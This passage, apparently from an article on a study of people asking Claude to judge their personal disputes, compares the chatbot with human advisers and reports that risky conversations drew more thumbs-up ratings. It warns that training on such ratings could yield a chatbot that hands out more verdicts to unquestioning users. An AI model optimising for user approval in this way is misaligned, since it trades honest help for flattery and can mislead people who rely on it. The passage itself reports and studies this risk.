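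The study has no comparison with human advisers. Some people ask a priest or an older sister whether they are in the wrong and accept the answer without argument. Nobody knows whether this is more or less common than it is among Claude's users. But a sister might refuse to judge, or ask for the partner's side of the story.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risks appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its chatbot only on such ratings could therefore end up with one that gives more verdicts to people who seldom question them.
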